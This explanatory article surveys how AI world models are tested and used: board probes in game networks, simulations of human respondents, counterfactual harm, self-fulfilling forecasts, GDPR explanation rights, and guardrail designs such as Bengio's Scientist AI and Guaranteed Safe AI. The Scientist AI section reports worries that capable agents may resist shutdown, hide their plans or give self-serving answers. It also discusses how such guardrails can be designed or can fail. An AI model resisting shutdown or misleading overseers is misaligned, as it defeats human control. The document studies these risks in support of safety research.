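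Results from games are mixed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a stricter test. They trained 24 fairly small networks on chess and checked whether any was sound, meaning that it never makes an illegal move, whatever legal sequence of moves came before.

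In ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had them play against a program that, as White, always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of these games. Another, trained on 16 million human games, did so in just under 40%, but the rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. None of the 24 networks always played legally. An opponent could deliberately exploit the gaps that caused the rare errors in ordinary play, and unusual circumstances could lead an agent into such gaps by accident.

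### Reading the board inside Othello-GPT

All these tests use only the network's inputs and outputs. The other approach is to read its internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules. After 20 million random games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because a version that never saw one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on complete games.

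To test whether the network represented the board internally, the team trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. They ran the network on many games and recorded its activity and the true contents of every square after each move. Without changing the network, they trained the probe on 80% of these records to predict whether a square was empty, black or white, and tested it on the rest. The probe's error rate fell to 1.7%, compared with about 25% for a probe on an untrained network. The untrained network is a useful baseline because even it passes on some information about the moves.

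That probe was itself a small neural network. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, was wrong at least 20% of the time, so the team concluded that the network did not represent the board in a simple linear form. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it is trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. A probe can therefore fail even when the network contains the information, because the researcher tested for it in the wrong form.

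A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. To find out, Li and colleagues changed the activity during a game. If the probe read a white disc on square E6, they adjusted the activity *x* in small steps until it read a black one:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this step in the later layers, which would otherwise restore some of the original information, and then had the network predict its next move. If the predicted moves are legal on the altered board, the network is using that information, and the experiments indicated that it was.

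### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The theorem about capable agents does not show whether an agent plans with the information it contains. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model-free agent trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban plans with such information.

For each square, one of the team's probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Each probe was linear and used only 32 numbers per square, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. To check this, the team trained similar probes on the picture of the puzzle, and these did far worse.

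Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route. The agent extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes dropped blocked ones. Its plans improved when the team made it wait five steps before moving.

Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. A linear probe has a vector *w* for each possible answer, such as "push left", and they added that vector to the agent's activity *g* at the chosen square:

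*g*′ = *g* + *w*

They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and tried to make it take the long one. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% with random vectors of similar size. In another 200 puzzles, they tried to make it push a box the long way round, which worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors.

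This is strong evidence that the agent predicts the results of its plans and acts on those predictions, though only in a small puzzle that it can see in full. The probes detect only what the agent plans to do, so they don't show whether it could predict the result of a push it would never include in a plan. An inspector would want to know whether an agent could predict the result of a harmful action, even one it would never plan.

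### What a probe can wrongly suggest

A probe can give a good result even when a network's world model is bad. For the taxi network trained on shortest routes, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network passed only 10% of the compression tests. It held information about its position but still gave different directions after equivalent routes. The 2024 team found the same with a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. A probe read more than 90% of the board's squares correctly, but the network's compression score was zero. The version trained on random games scored 98% on the compression test, so a network can pass it.

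Balogh and Jelasity also tried to confuse the chess networks by choosing moves that made the probe misread the board, and some of the networks' replies were illegal. In the networks trained on the most games, only 2% to 19% of these illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The correct board was usually available to the network when it made an illegal move. They found that the board had no causal role in the choice of move in most of the networks. Their probes read only the last layer, so earlier layers may have used the board in some other form.

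Probing a model for the present state also does not test its predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the exact state of a cart balancing a pole, but added errors to its predictions of what each action would do. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

They also found that building a world model into an agent, as LeCun recommends, doesn't make the model accurate. In three simple control tasks, they tested agents with explicit world models, including a version of Dreamer, by comparing the encodings that each model predicted with those it computed from what really happened. Agents that learned from images could earn high rewards even though their predictions were wrong after a few steps. For one of these agents, TD-MPC2, the team removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose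 actions, and planned with the predictor alone. Performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, so the other parts had been making up for a bad predictor. LeWM, a JEPA-type model, has no such parts, and its predictions from images were too poor to earn high rewards.

### Why the wrong map doesn't contradict the theorem

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that do reasonably well at every goal up to a certain depth. The taxi networks learned only one kind of task, getting from a start to a destination, and two of the three usually failed at it after a detour. Nobody could give them the either-or goals the proof relies on. They also had to work out the car's position from a list of turns, whereas the original proof assumes the agent sees the whole state.

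The theorem implies that an agent meeting its conditions would need a perfect street map. Each turn on a street map always leads to the same place, so every transition probability *P* is 0 or 1, and the factor *P*(1 − *P*) in the error bound is zero. Even an agent with a high failure rate *d* would need the exact map, provided *d* was below 1. The wrong map is therefore evidence that the taxi networks were not general agents in the theorem's sense, however good their directions looked.

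### Choosing a check

Most of these checks compare the network with a complete and correct description of the world. Manhattan has a street map and chess has rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how a clinic's patients will respond to a changed appointment. In the clinic's case, an inspector has to compare predictions with real outcomes. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes an agent's real-world performance as the gold standard for testing the world model it trained in, but adds that this performance reveals little about the causes of failure.

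The choice of test also depends on how much access the model's owner allows. The taxi tests use the probability of every possible turn. The 2024 team couldn't get such probabilities for the language models, so they asked the models in words whether each new clue was possible. In 2025, they couldn't retrain o3, Claude or Gemini for the orbit test because the companies keep the weights private. Outside evaluators can therefore find only the faults that their access lets them test for.

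| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, or share of legal next steps | Outputs | A wrong model that ordinary tasks don't expose |
| Compression and distinction tests | Many queries, usually with probabilities, and the true rules | Faults in settings where nobody knows the rules |
| Detours and adversarial moves | Many queries and the true rules | Faults that the search doesn't reach; passing doesn't prove soundness |
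| Working out transition probabilities from choices | Many queries to an agent that accepts unusual goals | Rare events, and whether the agent plans |
| Retraining on a new task, as with the orbits | Weights, or a service that allows retraining, and a model to test for | A good model of a different kind |
| Probe | Weights, and examples with known states | Whether the network uses the information, and whether its predictions are right |
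| Changing the internal activity | Weights, and a probe that works | Errors in the information that the network uses |
| Comparing predictions with what happened | An explicit world model, or an agent that states its predictions, and real outcomes | Harms too rare to be in the records, and whether the agent acts on its predictions |
| Performance in real use | Real outcomes | The cause of a failure, and harms that nobody records |

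## Predicting what an action will do to people

Most of the world models described so far predict objects, screens or games. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that this leaves out much of the harm AI can do, because AI's unforeseen effects fall on social life as much as on physical things. A chatbot can lead a user into a dangerous state of mind, or help to weaken institutions such as a free press, without doing any physical damage. Worden wants a world model to act as a guardrail, a separate program that can veto whatever a neural network proposes. Such a model would have to cover what people believe, how they relate to each other and how they will react. Chu and colleagues also list the social world, with its beliefs, goals and norms, as one of the four domains whose rules a world model has to respect.

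Worden also holds that engineers must write this guardrail as conventional software, so that they can prove how it behaves. Suppose a program multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 test problems right, a tester still can't be sure of the next one. A pocket calculator deserves more trust because engineers have a short theory of how it multiplies, from which they can prove that it works for every pair of numbers. Worden likens a neural network to the table. The only full theory of the network is a list of billions of connection weights, so nobody can safely extend good test results to new cases.

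If a tester picks 120 sums at random from those that users will really ask, and the program answers them all correctly, its failure rate is unlikely to be above 2.5%, however it works inside. This no longer holds if use changes or an opponent searches for inputs the program gets wrong, as happened to the chess networks. Researchers can also sometimes find a short theory of part of a network, as they did for the route plans inside the Sokoban agent.

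A bigger difficulty, on Worden's own account, is that theories of human behaviour have vague limits and mostly don't claim to predict what people will do, whereas Newton's theory predicts well within known limits. Worden calls a model that covers people "a daunting research challenge" and suggests that it should give wide ranges of possible outcomes, which would make the guardrail more cautious. If the model puts a message's chance of doing serious harm anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and the limit is 1%, the guardrail has to block the message. Such a guardrail would also block a lot of useful work, so its usefulness depends heavily on how well anyone can predict people.

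### Simulations of 1,052 people

The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model the material on one person and had it answer questions as that person would. Two weeks later the participants answered again, to measure how consistent their own answers were. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

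The table shows how many answers matched on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the average error in the games on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
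| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Predictions based on someone's age, race and politics were hardly better than giving everybody the most common answer. With the interview and the surveys, the simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. Researchers often report such results as a ratio to that consistency, which here would be 92%, but giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75% by that measure.

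None of the extra material helped with the games, which are closer to what an agent has to predict because the players had money at stake when they chose what to do. The simulated players chose more like someone who only wants to maximise earnings than the real players did.

### Telling one person from another

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared this "digital twin" with the person in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers were no closer to the person's than those of a model given only demographic details.

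The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Park and colleagues mainly report the share of a person's answers that the simulation matched, and on many questions most people agree. Peng and colleagues' correlation measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher than whom on a single question. In their example, two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic details might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but only the full twins' predictions show which person feels less in control. An organisation deciding whom to phone needs that kind of information.

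Peng and colleagues also asked new questions, whereas the General Social Survey is familiar material, and they mostly used the older GPT-4.1. One fault they found was that twins resembled the underlying model more than the person, but newer models may have fixed this. In Park and colleagues' current version, the full simulation agreed with the person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%.

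The largest test of 2026 also gave poor results for simulated individuals. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses barely changed its prediction of that person's choices, with changes between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A November 2026 study of personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, likewise warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured an individual.

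Binz and colleagues also found that training a raw language model to be a useful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. The decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, probably because this training rewards correct answers, while people make mistakes. An agent that simulates its own actions uses the assistant version of the model, so it may expect people to be more sensible than they are.

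Groups are easier to predict than individuals. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time on opinion surveys. It can run on a laptop and was trained without interviews or individual records.

### Minorities and averages

Predictions can be accurate on average but poor for a small group. If accuracy is 20 points lower for a group that makes up 5% of the people, overall accuracy drops by only one point. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education or income, and for those with strong political views in either direction.

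Richer information can narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups, but it can also widen them. In Park and colleagues' study, it cut the gap between education groups from 6.9 points to 2.7, which was no larger than the difference in how consistently those groups answered the survey themselves. But the interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, and the combined material widened the gap between groups with different religious attendance from 2.7 points to 3.9. Everyone in the study spoke English and had two hours to talk to a machine. The patients a clinic finds hardest to reach are probably the least likely to be in such data.

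### Predicting what an action changes

A world model has to predict the difference an action makes, and matching someone's opinions is only indirect evidence that it can. Park and colleagues' five experiments are a better test, because they gave different participants different versions of a situation. The simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic details and 4.9 with interviews and surveys. Psychologists measure an effect as the difference between groups divided by the spread within them. Simulated people vary too little, so part of the exaggeration comes from dividing by too small a number.

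The simulations ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, although five is a small number. In the one experiment with almost no real effect, simulations based on demographic details still showed a clear effect, while those that used interviews did not. An agent could perhaps use such a simulation to choose the better of two reminder letters, but it would be a poor guide to whether either letter was worth sending.

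### Accurate models and provable ones

Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, gives fairly direct evidence on Worden's demand for conventional software. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. For many of these experiments, psychologists had written compact mathematical models, which are much closer to the kind of theory Worden asks for. The team held back a tenth of the participants and scored each model by the average −log *p* of their actual choices, the quantity that *Imagine-then-Plan* minimises, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the compact models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. In terms of probability, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a 64% chance (e^−0.44) and the compact models gave it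 57%. Centaur did better than the compact models in all but one experiment. In a three-option game that was not in its training data, Centaur scored 0.42 (about 66%) and the compact model scored 0.98 (38%), when guessing would give 33%.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned how Centaur makes its predictions. They took four tasks that Centaur predicts especially well and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still beat the compact models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when given only the list of keys the person had pressed. It may be relying on people's habits, such as repeating or alternating a choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly criticises Centaur for modelling behaviour and leaving out the thinking behind it.

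Centaur did predict better with the real instructions, and in most of these tests it could still infer much of the task from the record of play. But the result matters for a world model used to predict how people will respond to a new instruction or a differently worded letter, because the wording is then the action. A predictor that does nearly as well without the wording would fail Chu and colleagues' test, in which changing the action should change the prediction.

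The evidence supports Worden's claim that a guardrail has to cover people, at least where the danger lies in how they will react. But it counts against building the predictor only from methods that engineers can prove correct, which would have made it less accurate on these tasks. A proof also would not cover the main risk, which is that the program is based on wrong assumptions about people. Worden asked several AI services to write a program that finds the area of a circle and to explain why it works, and suggests having a conventional proof checker reject the wrong answers. That works because geometry has axioms. Even if engineers prove that a program does its calculation correctly, its estimate of a patient's chance of turning up will be wrong if it is based on the assumption that everyone can afford the bus. Engineers could usefully prove something narrower, such as that the guardrail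 always blocks an action when the predicted harm is above the limit.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even a perfect prediction of what will happen to someone doesn't show whether an action harmed them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows outcomes for 100 patients on each treatment, assuming that a treatment works equally often whether or not the patient would have recovered without it.

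| | 50 who would have recovered untreated | 50 who would have died untreated | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 20 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 20 |

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at outcomes has no reason to prefer either. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived. Richens, who later led the work on the theorem about capable agents, and his co-authors define the harm of an action *a* as the average of

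max(0, *U*(outcome under the default) − *U*(outcome under *a*))

where *U* is how good the outcome is for the person and the default is what would otherwise have been done, here no treatment. If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit is the same sum the other way round, 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is why the averages can't separate them. An agent can take harm into account by maximising

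average *U* − λ × harm

With any λ above zero, it chooses treatment 1.

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. In a trial, 50 of 100 patients would survive without treatment and 80 of 100 with either drug. Those figures are consistent with either drug killing anywhere from 0 to 20 patients who would otherwise have lived. To narrow that range, a doctor has to know how each drug works, for example that the deaths under treatment 2 came from poisoning and not from the disease. Nayebi proved that even perfect transition probabilities generally don't contain this information.

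Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that comparing treatments in this way can produce a cycle. In their invented example, a sixth of patients with untreated latent tuberculosis die within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth, without side effects, and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of patients do better on the strong drugs than on nothing, and at least half do better on the weak drugs than on the strong ones. A doctor who followed these two comparisons would switch from no treatment to the strong drugs and then to the weak ones, which leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

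Sawant and Stensrud would instead compare average outcomes, which a trial can measure and which always give a consistent order, but treatments 1 and 2 then come out equal again. The circle appears because the pairwise comparisons count how many people do worse, ignore by how much, and change the default at each step. With a fixed default, the penalised score above gives each option a single number, so its ranking can't be circular. Somebody still has to choose the default. For a clinic's assistant, it might be leaving the booking alone, but measuring against the best available slot would make many more of the assistant's moves count as harmful.

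### Forecasts that change what people do

A planet's path does not depend on the forecast, but people's behaviour can. Suppose a job centre predicts how many people will miss their interviews. Without any reminders, 40% would. The higher the forecast, the more people the staff phone, and the calls reduce absences so that

share who miss = 0.4 − 0.6 × forecast

If the forecast is 40%, the staff's calls reduce absences to 16%, and the forecast looks badly wrong. The centre updates it to 16%, the staff make fewer calls, and absences rise to about 30%. After more rounds the forecast settles at 25%, where it is exactly right, but absences are higher than the 16% under the original forecast. The forecast now appears only to describe what people do, although the absence rate would be 40% without it.

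The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are impossible in general because publishing a forecast changes the outcome. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954 that if outcomes change smoothly with the forecast, some forecast must come true after publication, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that learning algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently even when outcomes change abruptly with the forecast, provided the forecasts may be partly random. He also proved that these forecasts can be useless, because they can match outcomes for every group checked and still explain none of the differences in outcomes between people.

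People also respond to predictions on purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes customers who rearrange their finances to get a better credit score, until the score no longer predicts who will repay. Predictions can also make themselves come true. If doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor prognosis, those patients do badly and the prognosis looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger in medicine.

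An auditor could therefore pass a harmful model after comparing its predictions with what happened, the check that seemed most practical for a clinic. The organisation could help by leaving a small random group out of whatever it does in response to the forecast. At the job centre, about 40% of that group would miss their interviews, which would show both the risk without a call and the effect of the calls. But people in that group would go without a call that might have helped them, which is easier to justify for a reminder than for a cancer treatment.

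### Who should hold a model of a particular person

The company that sells the model has the strongest technical case for holding it, because it sees failures across many customers and can correct them for everyone. Investors expect a market, and the start-up Simile raised $100 million to build on Park's work, according to Peng and colleagues. But the person being modeled usually has no dealings with the company and may not know that it exists. Outsiders may also be unable to check the company's results. Peng and colleagues note that the interview data behind the 2024 study are not public, and Park and colleagues warn that a closed model such as Claude can change between versions.

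An organisation that uses the predictions, such as a hospital or a lender, is better placed to find out whether they were right, and it often owes the person a duty of care. It may also be able to run an open model itself, without sending anyone's interviews to a vendor. Park and colleagues trained one such model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the interviews and surveys. It matched 75.2% of survey answers, more than Claude did, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. But the organisation and the person often want different things. An employer with a model of each employee could use it to find the lowest pay offer that employee would accept.

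If a person holds the model of themselves, they can correct it, delete it and decide which questions it is used to answer. They could even use it to negotiate on their behalf. But a loan applicant has a reason to alter the model to look more creditworthy, and a lender could refuse the loan unless the applicant hands it over. Few people could test such a model or keep it secure.

A model that helps someone make their own choices should belong to that person. If an organisation uses predictions to make decisions about people, it makes more sense for the organisation to hold the model, since it has to answer for the result, and for the vendor to supply a general model that contains no individual records. The test results also suggest that an organisation often doesn't need a model of the individual, because a reminder that the last message failed may work better.

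### What European law lets a person see

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. This is often the organisation that uses the model, with the vendor acting on its instructions, but a vendor that builds profiles for its own business is also a controller. Anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their personal data, including predictions about them, and for its source and recipients. They can also have inaccurate data corrected and transfer the data they provided to another service, though regulators don't interpret the right to transfer data as covering scores the company derived from it.

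The controller must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Dun & Bradstreet did not have to disclose the algorithm, and handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against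 the company's interest in secrecy in each case.

The vendor can have this duty too. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a company that only sells scores can't always send people to its customer for an explanation. If an employee really does weigh the score against other information, the machine isn't deciding alone. The person being scored can then still see the score but has a weaker claim to an explanation of it.

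The explanation the court describes also covers only how the model behaves. A customer may learn that another €200 a month in income would have secured the contract, but not whether they would have paid the bills, which is what the company wanted to predict. Someone who sees only their own case also can't find out whether the model is wrong more often about people like them. Finding that out requires an auditor who can see the predictions made about many people and what happened to those people afterwards.

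## Bengio's Scientist AI: a predictor kept separate from the agent

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, worries that an AI system trained to achieve goals may learn to give whatever answers help it achieve them. Nobody could then rely on its predictions about harm. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

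They worry that a very capable agent might resist shutdown or hide its plans even if nobody gave it a harmful goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and controls more resources. Networks that learn from human writing may also pick up people's drive for self-preservation. In the 2025 paper, a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, its goals and how much it can do in the world. Bengio wants to build an intelligent system without goals.

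Such a system could help scientists form hypotheses, help researchers design safer AI, or serve as a guardrail that checks what an agent is about to do. LeCun puts the world model inside the agent, which uses it to choose actions, while Bengio keeps it outside, where it can block them. An agent can also predict the results of its own actions, as WebDreamer does, but then the same network both proposes and evaluates each action.

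### Three theories about a phone list

Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories that would explain the data and gives each a probability. The other answers questions by weighing what follows from each theory. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory gains weight if it made the observed data more likely than its rivals did. The risk of an action is then the average over all theories:

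P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the clinic's assistant proposes to move an infusion and tell the patient by text message. The predictor has three theories about the phone list:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of a missed treatment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list is up to date | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| A few numbers are old | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
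| The list comes from an old backup | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Weighted risk | | | 0.0327 |

If the clinic has set a limit of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the move. More than nine tenths of the weighted risk comes from the least likely theory. The risk under the most likely theory is only a tenth of the limit, so the guardrail would have allowed the move if the predictor had used that theory alone.

New evidence can lift the block. Suppose the receptionist has already moved 20 infusions using the same list, and nobody missed a treatment. The chance of that is 98% under the first theory, 82% under the second and less than 0.1% under the third. The weights become about 81%, 19% and 0.01%, and the risk falls to 0.3%. But the assistant could not have collected this evidence itself, because the guardrail would have stopped it from moving the first infusion. Somebody has to supply the evidence in a safer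 way, for example by ringing a few numbers on the list.

### How much weight to give the worst theory

Averaging the risk can still hide a danger. With a limit of 0.05, the guardrail would allow the move, but the patient would face a 30% risk if the list really did come from an old backup. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Following whichever member predicts the most harm is safe, but it lets one eccentric member block everything.

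They propose two compromises. The simpler one picks the theory with the largest product of probability and harm, here the old backup, and uses its harm estimate of 0.3. They prove that with enough independent observations this estimate is never below the true risk, provided the true theory is among those considered. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

The second compromise also works when observations depend on each other, as they do when an agent's earlier actions affect what it sees later. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. In the example, the backup theory has 10% of the combined weight (0.1 out of 1) and the middle theory has 22% (0.2 out of 0.9). With α = 0.05, all three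 theories stay and the estimate is 0.3. If α rises to 0.15, the backup theory drops out, the estimate falls to 0.01, and the move just passes.

The guarantee requires α to be small. To be 95% sure that the true theory always stays among those the guardrail considers, α must be less than 0.05 times the probability the true theory had at the start. If that probability was 10%, α must be below 0.005. If the predictor started with a million equally likely theories, α must be below 0.00000005, and the guardrail would have to consider some very far-fetched theories.

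The team tested these rules in a game with ten levers. Each pull gave a reward, but a reward above a certain size counted as an explosion and ended the game, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. The agent had 1,024 theories about which levers gave high rewards. Over 10,000 games, the second rule with a small α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent got little reward. With middling values of α, the rule did about as well as the plain weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The more elaborate rule has a proof, but it brought no clear practical gain in this game.

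The game also showed a weakness in limiting the risk of each action separately. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let the agent blow up often when the limit was 10%. If every action has exactly a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. The clinic's 1% risks add up in the same way, so the clinic would also need a limit on total risk.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

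A predictor rewarded for being right could learn to make its forecasts come true. At the job centre described earlier, it would learn to forecast 25% absences rather than 40%, because the 25% forecast comes true, even though forecasting 40% leads to fewer absences.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this through "consequence-invariant" training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and nothing in training may reward it for what happens after people see its answers. Developers must not choose between two saved versions based on which forecast better in use. They can add later outcomes to the records for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

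The 2025 proposal suggested having the predictor say what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which for the job centre gives 40%. In the 2026 design, the predictor works out what would follow from each possible forecast, and ordinary code around it chooses which to publish by "explicit, audited criteria". That code would look for a forecast that comes true, so it would publish 25%. A manager who wanted more people at their interviews would prefer 40%, but the choice would be written down where an auditor could find and question it.

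The records must also separate facts from claims. A statement by the Flat Earth Society is recorded as something the society stated in 2025, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The clinic's data would likewise record that the list gives a certain number for a patient, not that the patient can be reached on it. A second network, the Explainer, generates statements relevant to a question, such as "this list comes from an old backup". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and what would follow if it were true. An auditor can read these statements much more easily than the encodings in a JEPA model.

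The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes that *R* and *C* are small.

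The theorem is about predictors that mislead and doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If nothing in the clinic's records suggests that the phone list is old, even a perfectly honest predictor will approve the move, and the patient will miss the infusion. The predictor would also need the model of people and their reactions that Worden calls for, and honesty would not make that model accurate.

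### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, presents a broader plan. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects mathematically, and a verifier that checks a system or its plan against the model and the specification. Ideally, the verifier produces a proof. People don't have to read the whole proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

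Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and probably includes most of the robot world models described earlier. Level 2 is a system that learns theories of cause and effect, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to established scientific models. Bengio's approach would normally be at this level. At level 3, subject experts have fully audited the theories. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is consistent with the laws of physics, which nobody is likely to produce for a model of a clinic's patients.

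Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to understand, and Centaur's advantage over the compact psychological models suggests they are right. They propose that the world model list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check every case. Suppose the assistant must keep a patient's Thursday slot until the patient confirms the one on Monday. The patient may confirm, refuse or never see the message, and in each case still has a booking. A verifier could prove this without predicting what the patient will do. However, the clinic must hold two slots at once, and the patient can still confirm and then fail to turn up.

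Scientist AI would give a probability in that situation, so it can be used more widely but gives weaker assurance. A proof also applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 69 steps has at least a 0.999⁶⁹, or about 93%, chance of being safe. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

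### What ARIA did with the idea

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

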